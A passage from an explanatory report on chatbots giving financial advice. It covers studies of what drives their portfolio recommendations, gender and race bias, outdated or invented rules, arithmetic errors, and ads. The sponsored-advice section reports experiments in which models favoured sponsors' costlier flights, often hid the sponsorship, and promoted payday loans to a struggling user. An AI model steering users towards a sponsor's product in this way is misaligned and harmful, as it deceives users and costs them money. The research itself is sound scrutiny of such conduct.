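| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

In their summary, Ross and Lo report that most models put 57–88% of the weight on risk tolerance, but the detailed results show that GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, relied on it less and spread the weight more widely. The amount of cash it recommended depended most on the client's existing liquid assets. Age and investment timeline had some influence on the models' recommendations, and income had very little.

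Web search had mixed effects. It cut the concentration score for GPT-4o's cash recommendations by 65%, but as the table shows, it made GPT-5.4 Mini rely more on risk tolerance. All four models spread clients' money across more types of investment when they searched, but the three GPT-5.4 models also recommended more similar portfolios to different clients, perhaps because their searches kept returning the same popular products. The models almost never searched unless the instructions required it.

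### Is it wrong to rely on one answer?

Two competent advisers can recommend different portfolios to the same client, so researchers can't simply mark a portfolio right or wrong. Ross and Lo accept this, but argue that one answer from the client shouldn't be enough to predict the right portfolio, because suitability depends on the client's whole situation.

Standard economics offers a counterexample. In a model that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, an investor who lives off savings alone should hold this proportion in shares:

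proportion in shares = expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, and the variance of their returns is 0.04. An investor with a risk aversion of 2 should then hold 62.5% in shares, and one with a risk aversion of 5 should hold 25%. Age and timeline don't appear in the formula, so an adviser who applied it perfectly would get the worst possible feature concentration score, 1.

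Another result in the same experiment shows that relying on one detail can be sensible. For tax-advantaged accounts, GPT-4o put 84% of the weight on whether the client was saving for education, and its concentration score was 0.70. The products included a 529 plan, an American account for education costs, and recommending it mainly to people with those costs is good advice even though it produces a high score.

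However, Merton's formula leaves out wages, which most chatbot users earn, and assumes that investors can adjust their spending if their savings shrink. Suppose two people each have $50,000 and call themselves aggressive investors, but one needs the money for a house deposit in two years and the other is saving for retirement in 30. If both put 80% in shares and prices fall by 40%, each is left with $34,000. The retirement saver can wait for a recovery, but the house buyer may no longer be able to buy. Ross and Lo describe this as the difference between willingness to take risk and capacity for it, and suitability rules require an adviser to consider both.

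A high concentration score is therefore a reason to look closer, ideally at pairs of clients like these. A quarter of the invented clients had a timeline of one to five years, so the low weight on timeline is a worrying sign. But that group ranges from people who need their money next year to people who can wait five years, and the score doesn't measure how many of them got an unsuitable portfolio.

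### What happens when the same person answers twice

Relying heavily on one answer causes trouble if that answer is unreliable, and reliability is easier to test because it doesn't require knowing the right portfolio. People often give different answers to the same question about risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US Federal Reserve survey that interviewed the same people in 2007 and 2009. Each time, respondents chose one of four statements about how much financial risk they were willing to take, from substantial risk to none. In 2009, 41% chose a different statement than they had in 2007.

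In October 2026 the researchers described 800 of these households to seven recent models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mistral Large 4, and Grok 4.7. They asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in shares, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, keeping all other facts the same.

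The recommended percentage in shares moved by 10 to 16 points on average, depending on the model, including households whose answer stayed the same. Where the answer changed, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points, so a household with $100,000 would have been told to move roughly $30,000 into or out of shares. Asking an identical question twice moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the change.

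The financial crisis gave some people good reasons to change their answer between 2007 and 2009, so the researchers repeated the test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points, and the models' advice shifted by 11 to 18 percentage points on average.

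Advice should respond to the answer to some extent, because it does reveal something about the client. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much by treating each answer as the person's real attitude plus random error. Their formula is:

weight on the answer = (reliability − share predictable from other facts) ÷ (1 − share predictable from other facts)

Reliability is the correlation between a person's two answers, which was 0.47 in the American survey. Facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in answers. The weight on a client's answer is therefore (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If the answer moves one level, an adviser should shift its estimate of the client's attitude by about a third of a level.

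The models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this method would. That comparison depends on debatable assumptions, including that the change in people's answers was random error. If some of the change was real, the answers are more reliable than they look. With a reliability of 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5's reaction would be about right and the other six models would still overreact by 30–50%. Clients under 40 got the least stable advice, with recommendations moving by about 20 points on average, compared with 10 points for clients aged 60 or over.

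Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most models' advice more stable, but clients who had said they would take no financial risk were then told to put 22% of their money in shares, up from 4%. That might be an improvement for someone who had picked the wrong statement, but the chatbot would be overriding a clear instruction from someone who meant it.

Asking the client worked much better. The researchers showed the models a client's previous answer and a new one that was one level away, then supplied a scripted reply to a question about the change. The shift in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client said the new answer was a mistake, and the models followed the change fully when the client said it was deliberate. A single question could fix much of the problem if a chatbot asked it, but the test doesn't show how often one would, because the researchers wrote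 the question. Real clients may also give vaguer replies.

### Different chatbots, same household

The choice of chatbot can also change the advice. Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) put the same three questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. They used the free versions during one week in August 2025, according to Quartz (2026), so newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested.

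The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a question about emergency savings for a 30-year-old with a spouse who didn't work, two children, no mortgage and an income of $100,000. The chatbots recommended between $19,500 and $37,500. Claude gave the highest figure, about $10,000 above the average of the others. If the family spends $5,000 a month, these amounts would last about four to seven and a half months, which is within or slightly above the usual advice to keep three to six months of expenses. The chatbots may therefore have applied the same rule of thumb with different guesses about the family's spending.

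Another question was how a similar family with a low tolerance for risk should invest $300,000. Gemini declined to suggest a portfolio and told the user to consult a professional. The other six chatbots, White reports, recommended between 15% and 40% in shares, while the 100-minus-age rule would have given 70%. Their low figures fit the finding that stated risk tolerance outweighs age.

The chatbots' answers on retirement withdrawals were more alike. The University of Georgia reports that all seven recommended 4%, but Quartz reports that two recommended 5% for some people, and White also says that two chose 5%. By either account, 4% was the usual answer, as it was in the lifetime simulation.

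In a more recent comparison, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 1,000 hypothetical investors and had each model choose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for every investor. All three models relied mainly on risk tolerance and timeline, but some recommended noticeably more risk than others to identical clients.

### Do women and men get the same advice?

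Women may get different advice because they ask different questions, or because a chatbot answers the same question differently when it comes from a woman. To separate these causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". They then compared women's messages that said "I am a woman" with men's messages that said "I am a man". GPT-5.2 advised the women to put 1.5 percentage points less in diversified share funds than the men.

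About two-thirds of this gap, 0.96 points, came from what people wrote. Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, and women more often mentioned debt and safe savings products. The other third, 0.54 points, came from the label alone. These figures describe a single year's advice, so they don't show how much of the $60,000 lifetime gap came from each source.

The part of the gap that comes from users' wording is easier to defend than the part that comes from the gender label. A woman who writes that she wants safe savings should probably get more cautious advice than a man who asks about stocks. But if her wording reflects a lack of confidence or experience, that advice may leave her other options unexplained. As for the label, women may be more cautious than men on average, but that is weak evidence about a particular woman, and the assumption doesn't appear in the advice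 she gets.

The label effect isn't limited to one model. *The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) tested 33 models from five companies with questions that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds than men. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the question gave more information about the investor. On a $100,000 portfolio, the gap is $1,800. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, a woman who follows the advice earns about $72 less in the first year. The loss grows over time, but changing an answer about risk had a much larger effect, moving the advice by 24 points or more.

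*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* found no significant effect of gender or ethnicity. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because the models it tested could choose only among three portfolios. A tendency to recommend 1.8 points less in shares would rarely move a client from "balanced" to "conservative".

Less direct signs of gender may also affect advice. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 requests for financial advice that mentioned the user's profession instead of their gender. The model gave people in stereotypically female professions less risky advice in simpler and more patronising language, according to Tel Aviv University's *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?* A profession can also suggest a person's pay and job security, which are legitimate reasons to change an investment recommendation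 but not to patronise the user. GPT-4 is an old model, so the result is better evidence of how such bias can arise than of how common it is today.

Gender can affect the subject of the advice as well as the amount of risk it recommends. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) reports that models recommended a broader range of job skills to men and more often directed women towards basic or traditionally feminine ones. The models also gave men more advanced tax and estate planning advice, including on the use of trusts. The skills advice could cost women more than a slightly smaller shareholding would, since it affects how much they earn. *Gender differences in financial advice*, which draws on records of about 27,000 meetings, shows that human advisers also treat men and women differently, recommending more expensive products to women.

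### Does race change the advice?

The evidence on race is less consistent. Choukhmane and colleagues also added "I am Black", "I am Asian" or "I am White" to messages that didn't mention race, and the labels made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's recommendations. What respondents wrote made a small difference. Messages from Black respondents led to 0.66 percentage points more in diversified share funds than messages from White respondents, and those from Asian respondents led to 0.65 points less.

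Cude and colleagues found much larger differences in some chatbots. According to Quartz, DeepSeek recommended that a household headed by an African American man put 75% of its portfolio in bonds, compared with 30% for otherwise identical households headed by a white man or a white woman, a difference of $135,000 on a $300,000 portfolio. Meta AI instead gave the African American man the highest proportion of shares. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek also recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. Chatterjee suggests that the advice may reflect an assumption that a man from a minority would take longer to find another job.

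Developers may train models not to react to explicit statements about race, which could explain its weak effect on GPT-5.2. Names or dialect might still influence the advice. But such training doesn't explain DeepSeek's answer, because the researchers stated the person's race there too. The companies may have trained their models differently, or chance may have played a part. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same message five times, the recommended percentage in shares typically varied by about 6.5 points, so small differences between individual answers mean little. DeepSeek's 45-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, but it concerns one hypothetical household and a version of the chatbot from August 2025.

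## How often do chatbots get rules, figures and sums wrong?

Published failure rates for chatbots' financial answers differ widely. The two strongest models in one late-2026 test scored over 96% on finance exams when they had web access. In another test that autumn, 17 models failed 57% of the time on average, but an answer failed if it missed a single required point. Differences in the questions, models and marking probably explain most of the gap, so no single error rate describes chatbots in general.

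### Where wrong figures come from

A rule may change after a model's training text ends. For *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, Jenkin (2026) asked the free version of ChatGPT about savings on 10 March 2026. It said that the Financial Services Compensation Scheme covers up to £85,000 if a British bank fails, but the limit had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. ChatGPT repeated the old figure when Jenkin asked specifically how much protection savings have. It gave the new one, with a link to the scheme's website, only after Jenkin asked for its source.

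An old web page can cause the same error, so turning on web search doesn't always help. Jenkin blamed ChatGPT's use of websites with out-of-date information. Savings rates are especially difficult because they can change within a week or two. In Rowe's podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Josh Wilson of Which? explains that a chatbot may find last month's best rate without detecting that it is no longer the best.

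Even a good, current page doesn't guarantee a good answer. In one Which? test, Copilot listed Which? as a source for a travel question but gave different advice. Finding the right information may be harder than using it, though. The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind* describes a test on company annual reports in which Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% of questions correctly, compared with 82.8% for people. The models' errors came mainly from failing to find information rather than misunderstanding it. Annual reports are very different from tax guidance, so the mix of errors may differ for household questions.

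A chatbot may also give a rule from the wrong country. When Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who followed the answer could leave out a relevant condition and have a claim refused.

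Chatbots sometimes invent rules. In one test, a model stated that people with student loans can stop repaying them if they move overseas, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report. British borrowers who move abroad still have to repay their loans, and would build up arrears if they stopped.

The other two common causes are mistakes in the user's question, which a chatbot may leave uncorrected, and faulty arithmetic.

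### Three rules that changed in 2025 and 2026

The harm from an outdated answer depends partly on whether the new rule is more generous than the old one. Britain has raised its deposit protection limit, so the old figure of £85,000 makes savers too cautious. Someone with £110,000 in one bank might move £25,000 elsewhere to stay within the old limit. If the second bank pays half a percentage point less, they lose £125 a year in interest.

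In January 2026, the US also doubled the amount families can withdraw each year from a child's 529 education savings plan for school costs without paying federal tax, from $10,000 to $20,000. A parent with an $18,000 school bill who relied on the old limit would withdraw only $10,000 and take the other $8,000 from other savings or borrow it. Some states tax withdrawals that the federal government doesn't. Farrington (2025), in *37% of Google AI Finance Answers Are Inaccurate in 2025*, found that Google's AI summary of what a 529 plan can pay for left out these state differences and was unclear about the rule on fees for standardised tests, which had also just changed.

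The third change was to federal Grad PLUS loans, which once let American graduate students borrow up to the full cost of their course. Congress closed these loans to new borrowers from 1 July 2026, and most new master's students can now borrow no more than $20,500 a year from the federal government. If a course costs $45,000 a year, a student who relies on a chatbot's outdated answer would be $24,500 short each year, and may find out only after turning down a cheaper university.

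### What the two Which? tests measured

Which? ran its first test in September 2025 and published the results that November. Researchers asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. They used a clean browser each time and a British IP address. Experts marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to seek professional help where appropriate.

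Which? published the second test, which covered only money, in about July 2026. Researchers put 15 questions on commonly searched subjects to the free versions of five tools. Experts gave each answer up to 20 marks for each of five qualities, including accuracy and honesty.

| Tool | 2025 test, all subjects | 2026 test, money only | Accuracy marks in 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
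| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

These are quality scores, so ChatGPT's 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. A correct answer could lose marks for being unclear or lacking a warning. Even the accuracy column shows average marks, so a tool could get 60% by making a small mistake in every answer or a serious one in a few. The two tests used different questions and marking schemes, so the lower scores in 2026 aren't evidence that the tools got worse.

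#### The £25,000 ISA question

The question about investing a £25,000 ISA allowance, which misled ChatGPT and Copilot, came from the 2025 test. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure to £20,000, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

A saver who followed the wrong answers would have paid £25,000 into ISAs in one tax year, £5,000 more than the rules allow. A single provider would probably refuse the excess. But providers can't see how much a customer has paid in elsewhere, so someone who split the money between two providers might not notice until they heard from HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC can tax the interest on the excess. If the £5,000 earned 4%, a higher-rate taxpayer who had used up their savings allowance would owe £80 on the £200 of interest. The saver would also have to sort out the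 breach of the tax rules.

Laughlin says the researchers included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each subject, so this was the test's only such question about money. The result shows that two popular tools could miss an obvious false premise in late 2025, but not how often they did so.

#### What the tools did well and badly in 2026

The tools were best at simple questions whose answers are easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth. All five correctly explained the two main types of equity release, which lets older homeowners take money out of their homes, and pointed out the risks. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, every tool sensibly asked about salary, and three also asked about the deposit.

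The chatbots did worse when the answer had changed. Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates from before October 2024, when the rate on shares rose from 20% to 24% for higher-rate taxpayers. A higher-rate taxpayer with a £10,000 taxable gain who relied on the old rate would set aside £2,000 but owe £2,400. ChatGPT recommended tracing a lost pension through the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. It also invented a product when asked for the best savings rates.

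Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI got different answers when it repeated the test with search turned on. Wilson replied on Rowe's podcast that many people could be harmed even if only one user in 10 or 20 got answers this bad. That is a good reason to worry about the errors, but Google is right that the test can't measure how common they are. Fifteen questions are also too few to show that Gemini, at 68%, is better than ChatGPT, at 60%.

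#### The savings-rate check

In the March 2026 check, Jenkin asked ChatGPT for the best savings rate and compared its answers with data from Moneyfacts, a company that tracks financial products.

| Account | ChatGPT's figure | Moneyfacts |
|---|---|---|
| Instant access, average | 2.15% | 2.4% |
| One-year fixed term, average | 3.85% | 3.79% |
| One-year fixed-term cash ISA, average | 3.85% | 3.76% |
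| Instant access, best | 4% to 4.5% | 5% |
| Instant-access cash ISA, best | Up to 4.39% | 4.55% |
| One-year fixed-term cash ISA, best | 4.1% to 4.3% | 4.2% |

Jenkin counts all of these as wrong, although the last range includes the correct rate. Most of the others are close. The largest error in an average rate, 0.25 percentage points, amounts to £62.50 a year in interest on £25,000. The 5% account paid that rate on only £3,000, so it would have been little help to someone with £25,000 to save.

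ChatGPT's claims about particular accounts were more likely to cost a saver money. It gave 4.5% as the rate at both Chase and Marcus, but Marcus was paying 3.75%, a difference of £187.50 a year on £25,000. Chase did pay 4.5%, but half of that was a temporary bonus, which ChatGPT didn't mention. Its general plan, to put £20,000 in a cash ISA and the remaining £5,000 in an instant-access account, was reasonable. When Jenkin asked the same question at other times, the figures and sources changed.

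### Are chatbots still bad at sums?

Early chatbots made absurd mistakes in financial calculations. The economist Gary Smith put 11 questions to ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard for the *Journal of Financial Planning*. Al-Sibai reports in *Top Chatbots Are Giving Horrible Financial Advice* that Smith found the answers grammatical and authoritative but full of errors in arithmetic and reasoning. The results Smith (2024) cites from such chatbots include an 11,878% return on a life insurance policy and a first-year return of minus 530% from buying a house. Developers have long since replaced those models.

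Smith ran another test with two students, Valentina Liberman and Isaac Warshaw, in March 2025. They describe it in Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2025). They asked four chatbots 12 questions and gave one point for a correct answer, half a point for sound analysis with faulty arithmetic, and nothing for faulty analysis. ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 12, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5. Some errors were very basic. For example, Grok added $3,700 in rent to $200 in utilities and got $4,900 instead of $3,900.

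Other errors came from using the wrong method. One question was about a $999.99 television that a customer could rent for $175.50 a month and own after 12 months. All four chatbots correctly worked out that the payments come to $2,106. DeepSeek then divided the extra $1,106.01 by the price and gave an annual interest rate of 110.6%. This would be right if the customer owed the full $999.99 all year, but each payment reduces the debt. The correct monthly rate, r, makes the 12 payments worth the price of the television today:

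999.99 = 175.50/(1 + r) + 175.50/(1 + r)² + … + 175.50/(1 + r)¹²

The answer is about 13.85% a month, or 166% a year. If the first payment is due at purchase, it is 213% a year. The researchers marked all four answers as flawed, but any of them would have shown a customer that the plan costs more than twice the price.

All four chatbots made a more harmful mistake when asked for the first-year return on buying a home. They counted the owner's costs but not the rent the owner no longer had to pay, and reported returns between −6.68% and −16.33%. By this method, buying a home to live in would look like a bad idea for almost everyone.

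Twelve questions are too few to establish an error rate, but larger tests in 2025 also found weak arithmetic. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) gave five models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 everyday calculations in finance, health, physics and other subjects. The models got 45–63% right. Rounding problems, which may be harmless in a household budget, made up 35% of the errors, and calculation mistakes made up 33%. The researchers work for Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators and has an interest in showing that chatbots can't replace them.

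By late 2026, calculation was a minor problem for good models. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) tested 12 models on Japanese finance exams and found that arithmetic errors were rare and that missing knowledge was the main cause of wrong answers. Many models can also write and run a short program to do a sum, which avoids the errors that come from predicting digits piece by piece.

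### Why some tests report failure rates of 35% or more

*ChatGPT Search Fails in 35% of Finance-Related Queries* (Vitali, 2025) reports a test in which Investing in the Web, a website that compares brokers, put 100 questions to ChatGPT with web search in November 2024. The reviewers judged 65 answers correct, 29 incomplete or misleading, and six wrong. *‘Well-Recognized Issues’* (Davis, 2025) combined the last two groups and reported that ChatGPT had answered 35% of the questions incorrectly.

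Some of the verdicts were matters of opinion. Vitali marked an answer about when to buy and sell investments as incorrect partly because it lacked statistics on how hard it is to time the market. Other errors were clearer. ChatGPT gave the reviewer, who was in Sweden, old figures for the average Swedish pension. Its answer on how to file taxes reflected the reviewer's location, but its answer on how to get a tax refund was written for an American.

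Farrington, who runs the American personal finance site The College Investor, tested Google AI Overviews in 2024 and again in 2025. The proportion of misleading, incomplete or incorrect answers fell from 43% to 37%, but the number marked incorrect fell only from 12 to 11. Eighteen answers improved and 14 got worse. The marking was strict. Google's summary answered "No" to a question about tax deductions for 529 plans, which is correct for federal tax, and mentioned state deductions further down. Farrington marked it incorrect because 34 states offer a deduction or credit. Listing a bank called "Sally May", apparently a garbled version of Sallie Mae, was a clear error.

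The 57% figure comes from Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. For Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), researchers asked 18 models 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and other subjects. They asked each question five times and left one retired model out of the average. In *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, Randall (2026) explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

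Chatbots most often failed by leaving something out. Missing figures, limits or deadlines made up 18.4% of failures, and other incomplete answers made up 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated ones for 2.3%. If each failure belongs to only one category, about 32% of all answers failed because they were incomplete, 3.5% because they contained an invented rule and 1.3% because they contained an outdated one. A chatbot can give an outdated answer only if the rule has changed, so the rate for questions about recent changes could be much higher than 1.3%.

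An omission can be as costly as a false statement. Someone who learns how to claim a tax relief but not the deadline may lose all of it. Other omissions are trivial, or easy to fix with a second question, but Saturn counts them all equally in its pass rate. Saturn's examples include some serious errors. 金融界 reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, got a pension tax rule wrong in a way that could have cost the user £17,500.

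Models passed only 12% of the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules and required exact figures, compared with 54% of the easiest, which needed no calculation. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, passed 61% overall and 33% of the hardest questions.

### Have late-2026 models improved?

The strongest late-2026 models answer questions about financial rules very accurately. Sugiura and colleagues tested them on 321 questions from six Japanese exams held between May and August 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs. Without any tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. With a terminal and web access, they scored 96.4% and 97.3%. Fable 5 got everything right without looking anything up on the written exam for financial planners, which covers pensions, insurance, tax and inheritance, but scored 79.4% on the harder exam for professional tax accountants.

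Web access helped weaker models much more. GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, rose from 57.7% to 87.6%. The researchers studied the searches of four models, which consulted the Japanese government's database of laws most often, a far better source than the Reddit threads that Which? found. Even with search, models that knew more beforehand generally did better, perhaps because they were better at deciding what to look up and how to use it.

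Exam questions remove several causes of error that affect ordinary users. Each prompt in this test named its exam and gave the date on which the law applied. The questions also supplied the facts needed for an answer, which people often leave out when they ask a chatbot. A score of 97% therefore measures performance on well-specified questions. A user who gives no country, date or income may get much worse answers.

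Models' scores on tax also varied in an earlier benchmark. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (May 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly perfect on subjects such as diversification and whether to rent or buy. But on personal income tax planning, six closed models, available only through their developers' services, scored between 40% and 100%. Six open models, which anyone can download, scored between 10% and 30%.

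The evidence on everyday questions is thinner. 金融界 reports that newer models generally beat older ones in Saturn's test, which suggests progress. But Randall doesn't say whether the models could search the web, and the test came before GPT-6 Astra. The College Investor's repeated test is the most direct comparison over time, but it covers only one product up to October 2025. Error rates have very probably fallen for people who use the best models with search, but none of these tests measures by how much.

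People who use free chatbots may see less of this improvement. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, according to Randall. The best free model, a version of ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, failed 56% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82% of the time. Someone who can't afford an adviser is less likely to pay for a better chatbot.

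## Can a chatbot steer users towards particular financial products?

A chatbot can steer someone towards an expensive product without making a false statement. If a user asks for a fund that tracks the American share market, the chatbot might accurately describe one that charges 1% a year and leave out a nearly identical one that charges 0.2%. If the user invests $10,000 and the market returns 6% a year before fees, the more expensive fund will be worth about $43,200 after 30 years, about $11,000 less than the cheaper one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar point about chatbot advertising in general, which can mislead even when the names, prices and links are correct.

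Payment is only one possible cause. The table lists the main routes and how much evidence there is for each.

| Route | Who gains | What the user sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads beside an answer | Advertiser and chatbot company | A labelled box | Documented in ChatGPT |
| Paid promotion inside an answer | Advertiser and chatbot company | What looks like ordinary advice | Shown in experiments; only feared in real financial answers |
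| Referral fees | Whoever passes the customer on | A link or application form | Partner apps exist; biased answers only feared |
| Commercial pages used as sources | The firm behind the page | A link or citation | Documented |
| Preference for familiar names | Large, well-known firms | A well-known name | Documented in older models |
| A firm's own assistant | The firm | The firm's own products | An obvious incentive, but little measurement |
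| Cheaper options left out | Sellers of more expensive products | Nothing unusual | Omissions measured for cars and electronics, not finance |

### Advertising beside an answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that adults may see them on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. The more expensive plans have no ads. People on the free plan can turn ads off, but they get fewer messages if they do and may lose tools such as image generation.

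OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, allow approved US advertisers to promote bank accounts, credit cards, insurance, mortgages, personal loans, brokerages and financial planning, among other products. They ban ads for credit repair, debt settlement and alternative investments such as gold bullion. Financial ads outside the US need OpenAI's specific approval.

Until April 2026, OpenAI kept ads out of all conversations about financial advice. It now excludes them only from sensitive ones, including those that reveal serious financial hardship or unstable housing. Under this policy, someone who says they can't pay the rent shouldn't see an ad for a loan. But if they ask only how to clear $6,000 of card debt, the automated systems that do most of the checking may treat them as an ordinary borrower.

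When several ads are eligible, OpenAI chooses between them based partly on relevance and partly on each advertiser's bid. Bidding can favour expensive products. A fund that charges 1% earns $100 in the first year from a customer who invests $10,000, while a fund that charges 0.2% earns $20, so the first can afford to bid more for that customer. OpenAI's ad policies also ban ads from government bodies, so a free public service can't buy a place next to a commercial rival.

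OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that they run on a separate system, and that ChatGPT can't see an ad unless the user shares it. Outsiders can't inspect that system, but its design makes the ads much like those beside ordinary search results. Financial firms have been slow to buy them. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* quotes one marketer who found it "a little bit worrisome" to make choices such as wealth management more automatic.

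ChatGPT isn't the only AI product with ads. Google extended them to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*. Each company sets its own rules, so OpenAI's policies are a poor guide to what users of other chatbots will see.

### Advertising inside an answer

A paid recommendation inside the answer would be much more powerful than one in a box underneath. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

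| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
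| By a chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placing sponsored books first had little effect, but people chose them nearly three times as often when a chatbot argued for them as when they used ordinary search. The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to people's choices. A rule that requires chatbots to label paid recommendations may therefore do little if the chatbot argues for the product.

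Many people might rely on a chatbot more when choosing a pension than when choosing a book, because they know roughly what they like to read but little about funds. But they might also be more careful with their savings than with a free book. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models would promote a sponsor's product at the user's expense. They told 23 models to act as a travel company's booking assistant and suggested that the models favour sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

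The models usually steered users without lying. In a related test, users asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or journey times, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the answers that mentioned such a flight. Telling models to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases. It backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, whose rates of recommending the sponsored flight often exceeded 90% after that instruction.

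In one test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the researchers told each model to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A payday loan that costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks has an annual interest rate of about 390%, so it would rarely help someone in that position. Nine of the ten models promoted the lenders in at least 60% of their answers. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, which shows that a model can decline a sponsor's request when the product is likely to harm the user.

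Maier and colleagues repeated the payday test with other models and got even higher rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the loans in all 200 of their answers, and ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the researchers counted an answer as promotion if it included a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even in a warning. They checked 30 answers by hand and estimated that fewer than 2% of all answers were miscounted. Thirty is too few to support that estimate, because even if all 30 were counted correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. The promotion rates may therefore be slightly exaggerated, but they are still striking.

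These experiments show how models behave when a company asks them to favour a sponsor, but not that any major chatbot company does so. The fear is that commercial pressure will eventually affect the answers. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model that its developer had trained to earn advertising revenue. Such training would be harder to detect than an instruction because there would be no written request to favour anyone.

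Users can reduce some of this steering by asking for a neutral comparison table first. When Maier and colleagues had the user do this, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models, and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. However, the researchers had given each model both flights. If a chatbot has to find savings accounts itself, its table will leave out any it misses.

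### Referral fees and linked accounts

A referral fee is a payment for sending a customer to a seller, usually made only if the customer applies or buys something. It creates a stronger conflict of interest than an ordinary ad because the company earning the fee benefits when the user accepts the recommendation. If one card issuer pays $150 per new customer and another with a better card pays nothing, a company that earns referral fees has a reason to recommend the first card.

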